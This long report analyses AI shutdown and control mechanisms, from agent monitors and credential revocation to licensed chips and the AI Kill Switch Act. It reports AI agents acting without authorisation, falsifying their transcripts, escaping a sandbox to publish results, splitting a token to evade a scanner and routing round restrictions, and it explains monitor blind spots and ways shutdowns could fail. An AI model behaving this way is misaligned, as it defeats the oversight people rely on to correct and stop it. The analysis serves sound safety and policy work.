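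Stopping systems faster leads to more false stops. OpenAI's description of the monitor gives no false-alarm rate, so the size of the problem is unknown, but a hypothetical rate shows how it grows with the number of agents. The ExploitGym tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alarm about one agent in 10,000, a test with 20,000 agents would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. That would hardly matter if an alarm stopped only the agent concerned, but if it stopped the whole test, the test would rarely finish.

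Stopping individual agents would not have been enough in July, because roughly 1,200 of them were sharing discoveries and others could have continued the work. An automatic system could first cut the suspect agents' network connections and access to shared storage, then stop the whole test if a second check confirmed the alarm. That would limit the damage from a false alarm without leaving those agents online for another half-hour during a real attack.

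In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool use by its forthcoming Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. A false stop in a research test mainly wastes time and money. The same automatic rule applied to customers' agents could interrupt work at a hospital or a bank, so a false-alarm rate that is acceptable in research may be far too high for customers.

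### Trusting one AI to stop another

The monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that reading it can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The July agents were often frank, and some wrote that what they were doing was unauthorised but did it anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, then treated that post as authorisation.

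An agent that knows somebody is reading its transcript may be less frank. The ExploitGym agents believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An agent could make it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the monitors use a record separate from the transcripts. That record would be a critical part of the shutdown mechanism, and neither the agents nor the engineers responsible for them should be able to write to it.

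The best public figures on a monitor's blind spots come from Anthropic, which tested an AI monitor as part of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Axios reports that Anthropic ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had a 50% chance of catching each attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten runs, so chance does not explain the 20 consistent misses. Running the monitor again or adding more copies of it would do little to catch those attacks, because every copy would have the same blind spots, just as the Ariane 5 rocket's identical backup computer had the same fault as the first.

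These attacks were designed to be difficult, and newer monitors may do better. But the result is a reason not to make one AI monitor the only trigger for a shutdown. Conventional security alarms, such as the one that detected the credential misuse on 19 July, detect different signs and may catch what the monitor misses. They need protection too, because the agents had obtained credentials for the tool that raised the 19 July alert within three hours of it.

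OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had been told to post a test's results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on a public code site. In another case, it split a password-like token into pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. After pausing access, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work and replayed some of the earlier incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

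When this monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work if they decide the alarm was false. The user is often best placed to understand what the model was doing, but also most wants the task finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. That is reasonable, given how chemical plant operators react to too many false trips. But tuning also lets whoever sets the threshold quietly disable the monitor, so changes to the threshold need independent review.

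The pause also could not undo what the model had already published. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the programming contest had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The commentator thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the problem in detail, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer for models that keep trying to get around restrictions. This is a serious objection, because such a model gets many attempts and the monitor has to keep catching them. It is a reason to train models better, but not to do without monitors in the meantime. OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

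### Withdrawing a model that customers use

The models that OpenAI stopped were in research or limited internal use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were already deployed. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare.

The decision came from outside Anthropic, so nobody there had to notice a dangerous agent. The case shows that an official order can remove a leading commercial model from use, at least when the developer complies. It is poor evidence about a developer that wants to resist or a model that is trying to keep running. Anthropic restored the models, so it must have kept usable copies of the weights. In the grades set out at the beginning, the withdrawal was therefore at most a shutdown and did not put the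 weights out of reach.

Nineteen days is a long time for businesses that had built products on either model. They had to wait or switch to another model, which can mean testing a product again because the substitute may respond differently to the same instructions. Customers lose the service whether the order to stop is wise, mistaken or forged. A company should be able to reverse a forged order much more quickly, but only if it can establish that the order was forged. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for such interruptions, after members of Congress introduced three bills on controlling AI systems between July and September.

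A company can also withdraw one capability and keep the model running. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

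In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By the time anybody noticed, there was no running agent left to halt. A rule that gives staff 30 minutes to respond would not have helped, because the 30 minutes begin only when a person or system raises an alarm.

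Cutting off the internet for every evaluation rules out tests that need live websites, but it covers all models at once, which prevents a checkpoint from being overlooked, as one was at OpenAI. The cutoff still needs testing, because OpenAI's sandboxes also had no direct internet access and the agents got out through a service that did. Anthropic would have to check every shared service its test agents can reach, preferably by letting a capable agent look for a way out under controlled conditions.

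### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

People at xAI changed the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, without permission twice in three months. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before users write anything.

In February 2025, users found that the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, believing it would help. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

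The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It did not publicly name the person. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, which it said had been "circumvented".

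xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Only the added checks would prevent a change. The other two measures would help people notice one afterwards, as users had already done in both cases. Publication works only if the published prompt is the one Grok is actually using, which an outsider can't easily confirm.

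These cases are direct evidence that one insider could alter a widely used AI system without access to its weights or servers. Users found the changes quickly because the effects were conspicuous. But if an insider deleted a line telling an agent to accept shutdown, ordinary conversations would show no sign of it, and the change could go unnoticed until somebody ordered a shutdown. The May case also shows why the software that installs the prompt has to enforce review. If an employee can install a prompt without the reviewer's approval, the review depends on that employee's good behaviour.

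### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Company reports are the only source for much of this, and some are unusually candid. OpenAI published the decision of 27 June, even though it reflects badly on the company, and gave times precise enough for outsiders to calculate the delays. No laboratory experiment would have revealed the forgotten checkpoint or the failure to pass on what an internal team had seen in May.

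The companies still choose what to disclose. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions. But their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or its plans for preventing another, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The account of the stop therefore rests largely on OpenAI's word, even though outsiders examined how the agents behaved. METR also acknowledged that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Before publishing its report, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported.

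The known cases are also a skewed sample. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and users exposed both changes to Grok. A company that discovers and stops a problem inside its own systems may never mention it. The unreported cases could include quick, successful stops as well as embarrassing failures, so nobody can calculate from the known cases how often a stop works.

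No one set out to defeat the stop in any of these cases. The OpenAI responders wanted to end the runs once they understood them, Anthropic complied with the government's order, and whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 did not, as far as xAI has disclosed, try to prevent the company from changing it back. OpenAI's stop on 19 July took five and a half hours with cooperative staff. It could have taken far longer if one of the responders had been compromised.

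## Where a shutdown can be enforced: engineering proposals from software to chips

To stop its agents in July 2026, OpenAI ended runs, removed accounts, cut network access and locked the weights, each as a separate step. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions". *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sets out a scheme for sorting such actions. The three work with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

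In this scheme, an intervention level is a layer of software or equipment at which someone can interrupt an AI system. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control of that layer, who may not be the system's developer. The intervention action is what the owner does, which can be narrow or broad. At the network level, for example, the owner can block one address or disconnect many. The table applies the scheme to six levels. Its times are rough estimates of how long a prepared team would take after the owner receives the order.

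| Level | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | Insider who could block or misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | The business running the agent, or a service the agent uses | Seconds to hours | Other programs that share the credential | Administrator who can issue new credentials |
| Serving software | The developer or host of the model | Seconds to minutes on each platform | Other users of the same servers | Engineer who can change or restart the software |
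| Network | Data-centre staff, internet providers, the target of an attack | Seconds to minutes | Everything else behind the blocked address | Engineer who can add an exception |
| Cloud | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Everything in the customer's account | Employee who can delay a suspension or lift it |
| Chips | The data-centre operator or, in some proposals, whoever issues licences | Seconds to days | All other work on the chip | Holder of the signing key, or a chip designer |
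| Electric power | The building's operator | Seconds | The whole room or building | Technician who controls the backup supply |

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever issues a shutdown order needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who is responsible for doing so and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A company can settle the contact details in advance. It should have someone other than the person responsible for the shutdown check that it worked, because that person, if compromised, can falsely report that the servers are off.

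### From credentials to the power supply

Revoking a credential is usually the narrowest action, but an agent may have passed some of its authority to other agents. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking one credential also cancels every credential derived from it, down the chain of sub-agents. This would not cancel credentials the agent obtained another way, such as the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created for themselves.

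The speed of revocation depends on how services check credentials. A service that checks with the issuer on every request will refuse the agent immediately, while one that accepts a signed pass until it expires may keep accepting it for another hour. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses the further problem of tasks that an agent has delegated or that run in the background.

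The next level is the software that runs the agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, runs agents in sandboxes. When an operator restarts a sandbox, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones. When an operator deletes a sandbox, the suspended agent in it cannot resume. An insider with permission to restart sandboxes could therefore give a suspended agent working credentials again, so a company should grant permission to restart separately from permission to stop.

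NVIDIA's newer product, Sentry, monitors agents from hardware that is isolated from the server they run on, so someone who takes over the server does not automatically control Sentry. NVIDIA (2026) advertises containment "in milliseconds", which according to *Law at the Speed of AI* refers to an agent that tries to leave its boundary. Harmful work inside the boundary still has to be recognised before it can be stopped. OpenAI's delay on 19 July came before anyone began to end the runs, so a faster switch would not have shortened it.

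A network block leaves the model running but limits what it can affect. It is often the only action a victim can take, as it was for Hugging Face. Operators who cut their own network need to keep a separate management connection, or they will be unable to confirm that the agents have stopped.

Cloud companies can suspend an account, withdraw chips from it or refuse to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of controlling AI computing on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates these cloud controls "currently deployable" because cloud companies already use them widely. The controls do not affect a customer's own machines, and a customer can move to a provider in another country. Suspending an account may also cut investigators off from logs stored in it, so the customer should store those logs elsewhere.

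Some governments want cloud services that the United States cannot shut off. According to an article in Lawfare, a US order to Anthropic in June 2026 suspended foreign nationals' access to the company's two leading models, even at allied institutions. The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance, with the highest free of interference by any country outside the EU. That would protect European agencies from an unwarranted shutdown ordered abroad, but it would also increase the number of owners who would have to agree before a dangerous system could be halted everywhere.

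Cutting the power is the bluntest way to shut down an AI system, and nobody can reverse it through software. But data centres have backup batteries and generators, so the servers may keep running for hours after a power company disconnects the building. The building's staff have to cut the supply between the backup and the servers. Doing so also stops other customers' work and erases whatever was in the servers' memory, which investigators may need.

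A company can prepare shutdown mechanisms at two levels in case one fails, preferably with a different employer's staff controlling each. If the same administrator's login controls both the serving software and the cloud account, one corrupt administrator can block both mechanisms.

### Chips that need a licence to run

All these actions require an owner who can find the system and is willing to act. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* starts from the case with no such owner. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to stolen or diverted chips in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. The chips he proposes would stop by themselves unless they kept receiving permission to run.

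The general idea is called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords, each of which unlocks a set amount of computing. Petrie described an early version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). It uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and works as follows:

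1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the number of clock cycles it may run and carries a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is meant for this chip and that nobody has used it before.
3. The chip adds the licensed amount to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

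The chip does not need an internet connection, because somebody can bring the licence on a storage device.

The firmware version checks licences in one place on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes replacing that single check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple, essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. It generates a random number (a nonce) and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence cannot be reused. Its usage allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.

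A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Anyone trying to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This redundancy doesn't protect against a design flaw that all the blocks share, so Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

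Chips would need too many licences for human key-holders to sign each one. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. People could approve a general instruction, such as renewing a list of chips until Friday, but a computer would have to sign the licences. An insider who controlled that computer could keep renewing chips after the key-holders had voted to stop. To prevent this, the signing computer could require fresh approval from several key-holders every few days.

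The meter also measures work rather than time. A licence meant to cover three days of full use would last a month on a chip running at a tenth of that rate, so a slow-running system could continue for weeks after a decision to stop it. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back. The 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, and each spare would further delay the stop.

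A third design could do more than switch a chip on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor, the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out, and could enforce rules about how much computing the owner does and for what. If its sensors detected an intrusion, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips, added to existing ones or made with firmware alone. Ansari thinks one enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it would be a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor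 would slow the AI chip down.

### What exists and what is only designed

Several of the necessary parts are already on sale. Ansari reports that the H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with validly signed firmware, and can prove to a remote computer what software it is running. It also has counters that record how many operations it performs, though engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Intel's On Demand programme has let customers unlock processor features by buying a licence.

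Nobody has combined these parts into an AI chip that stops when an outside authority withholds a licence. Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari ranks a scheme in which several parties must jointly approve a large training run one category lower, as speculative. Its designers would still have to decide how to manage the keys and what happens when one party does not respond.

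Ansari cites a development time of 18 months to four years, and the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If leading chip companies began now, the chips would be in wide use sometime between 2032 and 2034. Until then, a shutdown has to rely on the other levels.

Some proposals would slow an unlicensed chip instead of halting it. In one that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would make it useless for most commercial purposes, but 10,000 such chips could still do as much work as 100 normal ones, so an AI system with many chips could keep acting, though slowly. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that throttling should be adjustable because a complete halt is too drastic for many threats and disrupts everyone else using the chip. Operators could then act earlier, on weaker evidence, but they would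 still need another way to stop the system completely.

### How far the comparison with a weapon lock goes

A permissive action link sits deep inside a nuclear weapon so that anyone who tries to remove it is likely to damage the weapon. Petrie spreads security blocks among a chip's working circuits for much the same reason. The guarantee processor's fuses resemble the protective skin that disables a weapon if it is pierced. The people who hold the weapon or the chip do not hold the secret that unlocks it.

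A licensed chip is stricter than the weapon's lock in one respect, because it locks itself when the allowance runs out, even if its owner was trustworthy when the licence arrived. Once a crew enters the right code, the weapon stays unlocked until somebody locks it again, so an officer who turns traitor afterwards can still use it.

The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in 1968, and soldiers guarded them under a two-person rule. But AI chips number in the millions and sit in commercial buildings, where the owner can examine them in private for as long as they like. Ansari concludes that designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering to an inspector, since they cannot expect to make tampering impossible. Such chips help only if inspectors visit and can impose a penalty.

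A compromised secret would also be harder to replace in Petrie's design than in many of the later weapon locks, whose codes crews could change. Petrie would build the public key, which the chip uses to check signatures, permanently into the circuit. Nobody could then alter the key by mistake or on purpose, even to replace it after the matching private key was stolen. The thief could issue valid licences to those chips for as long as the chips worked. Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage.

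Firmware has the opposite weakness. The manufacturer can remotely update every chip to replace a stolen key or correct a mistake. But an insider who can sign updates could use the same route to remove the licence check from all of them, whereas a maintenance worker at a missile base could not have unlocked every American weapon in one step.

### The case against a built-in switch

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied this in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also argued that nobody should ever build such controls.

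The company wrote that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable computers everywhere. The company's chips run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. An opinion article in CyberScoop used the same example to argue against the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026.

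Supporters of licensing can partly answer this. Petrie's design is public, unlike the secret back door that NVIDIA condemned, and it is meant for AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres, not for the processor in a scanner. The lock is also spread across thousands of separate blocks, so it has no single weak point inside the chip. But hospitals increasingly depend on models that run in data centres, and somebody could still stop everything through the single authority that signs the licences.

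The harder disagreement is about who should have control. NVIDIA accepts tools that customers choose and operate themselves, and Sentry appears to fit that description. Such a tool works well when the customer wants to stop a misbehaving agent, but if the customer's managers are the compromised insiders, they can switch it off. A licence issued from outside is meant for that situation, and it works only if the owner can't control it.

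Foreign buyers reasonably fear the same feature. Castro (2024) warned in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that it would raise chipmakers' costs and make users worry that the U.S. government could order a shutdown on its own. Petrie and colleagues have suggested that several governments share control of the licences. If all of them had to approve each renewal, any one could stop the chips by refusing. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

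Whoever holds the signing keys has to guard against theft and loss. A thief could keep any chip running, while an attacker who destroyed every copy of a key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" for governments and identifies forged licences as a main risk.

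False stops could come from small faults as well as from attacks. If one chip in 10,000 wrongly rejected its licence on any given day, a model spread over 64 chips would lose a chip about twice a year, which operators could manage with spares. A failure of the licensing service would be more serious because it would affect all the chips at once.

Longer licences give engineers more time to repair the service but delay a shutdown. If each chip renewed a three-day licence every day, a chip in constant use would run for at least two more days after a service failure or a decision to stop. Licences are therefore more useful for stopping chips that no one can reach than for handling an emergency in a known building.

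### Insiders in the supply chain

Someone who helps design or manufacture a chip could plant a hidden way to bypass or trigger the security blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

Sampling works best against widespread tampering. If an insider has altered 1 per cent of the chips, inspectors who examine 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the insider has altered only one in 10,000, inspectors would need to examine, and so destroy, about 30,000 chips for the same chance. Yet a few hundred altered chips could be enough to run a dangerous model. If an insider has put a flaw into the design itself, every sample contains it but it is hard to recognise, so the auditors should not work for the company that made the design.

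The factory that installs secret keys and the office that signs firmware are also sensitive points, and buyers have little chance of checking either. At Bybit, one supplier's altered web page deceived all the key-holders. A dominant chipmaker would be in a similar position to that supplier if its hardware both ran the AI system and enforced the shutdown.

### Stopping when contact is lost

A dead man's switch acts when a person fails to do something. On a train, for example, it applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a handle. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes a simple version for AI, in which a mechanical timer would cut power to a group of chips unless a human operator kept resetting it. Nobody would have to detect a problem first. The proposal is meant for early systems, and the post concedes that a superintelligent one could get around any such device.

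One example in the post uses a one-week timer. If the operators lost control just after a reset, the system would have seven more days to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. A shorter timer would limit the damage but make false stops more likely, for instance when the person on duty was ill.

Different levels could use timers of different lengths. The program that holds an agent's credentials might stop acting after a minute without contact from its supervisor, because restarting one agent causes little disruption, while the timer on a building's power might allow several days.

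If a system stops when it loses contact, an insider who can disconnect a cable could also cause a false stop without holding any key. The usual remedy is a second route that different people control. For chip licences, Petrie suggests satellite links or storage devices that someone carries to the site.

Readers of the post raised two objections. One was that a person who can withhold the reset could blackmail an advanced AI system by threatening to let it stop. Dividing the power to reset among several people would help, because none of them could carry out the threat alone. The other was that the switch affects only the machines it is attached to, so it fails if the system copies itself elsewhere or persuades a person to copy it.

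### Copies beyond the reach of the switch

The second objection, which applies to every level in the table, is that the weights are a file that can be copied and run on other machines. Credentials, cloud accounts, licences and power supplies are all tied to particular accounts or machines. If an insider copies the weights before a shutdown, the mechanism can still stop the company's own systems but not a copy running elsewhere. The weights of open-weight models are already public, so no leak is needed, and Ansari notes that developers cannot repair the released copies either.

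Preventing the first copy of the weights is therefore part of the shutdown mechanism. A company can require two people for any export of the weights and also limit how fast the servers that store them can send data. If the weights occupied one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. The engineer who sets the limit should not be able to raise it alone.

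Licensing chips would only slowly narrow the choice of machines on which a stolen copy could run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in use will keep working for a long time after new ones come with controls. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and every new chip were licensed from now on, today's chips would provide about 19 per cent of the total after two years and 4 per cent after four. A copy of a large model may need only tens of these older chips, so licensing would do more to limit how many copies run, and how powerful their successors become, than to prevent a copy from running at all.

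Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat this spread as one of the main unknowns. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. They use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. They acknowledge that nobody has a detailed design, and they list questions that would have to be settled to produce one.

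Some of these questions are about how to balance false alarms against missed dangers, who should control the switch, and whether a first version could cover the United States alone. Others are about insiders. Barnett and Scher ask how to keep officials from using the switch to seize power, and how to stop a misaligned AI system from using it to shut down other AI systems.

They also ask how far advanced models could spread before an off switch became impossible. They suggest several tests for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, including whether the world could still build an off switch if everyone had the weights. A developer would have to apply that test before publishing the model, since no later order could retrieve the copies. They ask, too, whether governments could delay the deployment of autonomous systems that a switch might not be able to control, for example through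 an international agreement on monitoring them.

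## Who may order a shutdown: the laws and bills

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two leading models. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it or what standard to apply.

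American lawmakers have since proposed several sets of rules. They disagree most about who should order a shutdown, and have paid less attention to how recipients can tell that an order is genuine or what happens if one of them sabotages it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. He called it necessary to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). His House draft, dated 13 July, sets out the details.

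The draft covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to issue rules. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

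The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is credible evidence of a coming incident. One is to move whatever depends on the AI system to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That could keep a hospital running through a shutdown, but an earlier version may share the fault; in July 2026 OpenAI had to stop a whole family of related models.

The secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would qualify:

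- Someone sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls loss of control.

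The loss-of-control test is easy to meet. An agent in a power station could meet it by ignoring its operator's instructions, even if no one was harmed. This lets the secretary act early, but it leaves a great deal to one official's judgement.

The draft does not count anything that happens during red-teaming (staged attacks to find a system's weaknesses) or "other structured testing" as a covered incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. They had clearly left the controlled environment that the draft requires for red-teaming, but the draft does not define "other structured testing", so the company's lawyers could dispute the secretary's authority during an emergency.

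Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and an unanswered request counts as refused. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service off for a week before the secretary's time to answer ran out. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Such courts can generally suspend an agency's order during review, but the company would have to persuade the judges to do so.

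A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than this from a single system would lose less by paying the fine than by keeping the system off. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to comply, which is probably the stronger threat for the largest developers.

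### Forged orders, untested switches and sabotage

The draft does not require the secretary to sign an order digitally, the company to check where it came from, or anyone to run drills. The secretary would have to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and these could cover authentication and drills.

One official can give the order alone. Sole authority is easier to defend for a stop order than for a missile launch, because each additional approval gives someone else the power to block a legitimate shutdown. Requiring the other two officials to agree would also offer less protection against a false stop order than it appears to. The president appoints all three and can dismiss them, so the White House could pressure all three into signing.

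The draft does more about sabotage. It treats any interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as a covered incident, including when an engineer ignores the instruction, an executive countermands it or an AI agent blocks it. The instruction does not have to come from the government. The company must report the interference within 15 days of learning of it, and the secretary can issue their own order even if no one has been hurt.

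This provision covers an insider who refuses to act, and probably one who restarts the system in defiance of an order. It less clearly covers someone who disables the mechanism months in advance, because there is not yet an instruction to interfere with. If the AI system disabled the mechanism, that would count as loss of control, but the draft has no equivalent for people. A malicious false stop does not appear to be a covered incident, so a company that cut off hundreds of hospitals because of a forged order would not have to report it under this bill.

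Another clause could excuse the sabotage that is hardest to detect. A "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If an insider secretly broke the shutdown control, the company might discover the damage only when an order arrived, because drills are not compulsory. It could then call the fault a technical defect and take up to 30 days to repair it without penalty, while the system kept running. The clause is presumably meant to spare companies from fines for trivial faults. Congress could keep it for routine compliance but exclude failures to carry out an emergency order.

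After a company confirms that it has complied, the secretary must verify this by an audit, an inspection or some other technical review. This is a good safeguard because the people who might lie about a shutdown are not the ones checking it. But the duty to verify begins only when the company confirms, and the draft sets no deadline for confirming beyond "as soon as practicable". The secretary could still investigate a company that stalled. Stalling would be less useful if the draft set a fixed deadline after which inspectors would go in even if the company had not confirmed.

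The bill fines the company but adds no penalty for individuals, though an employee who took a bribe to block the order might face prosecution under other laws. It also has no procedure for restarting a system. An order does not expire, and apart from the appeals, the bill does not specify who may lift it or what they would need to check. Perez's complaint that lawmakers neglect the conditions for reopening applies to this bill too.

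### California's second attempt

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", halting training and every copy the developer controlled. Developers would have decided when to use it, under conditions they had to write down in advance. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down a customer's model, so people who did not work for the developer could have stopped it. Lieu's draft has no equivalent duty for companies that only rent out computers.

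Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He asked experts for alternatives, and their June 2025 report supported whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The law that followed, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days according to a California State Assembly analysis.

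After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom revived the kill switch proposal he had vetoed, as *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, told state agencies to consult national experts and advise him on several changes to the law. One change would require a kill switch for the most advanced models and have an independent organisation check repeatedly that it works. Lieu's draft lacks these repeated outside checks, which could reveal that a control had decayed, or that someone had disabled it, before anyone needed it.

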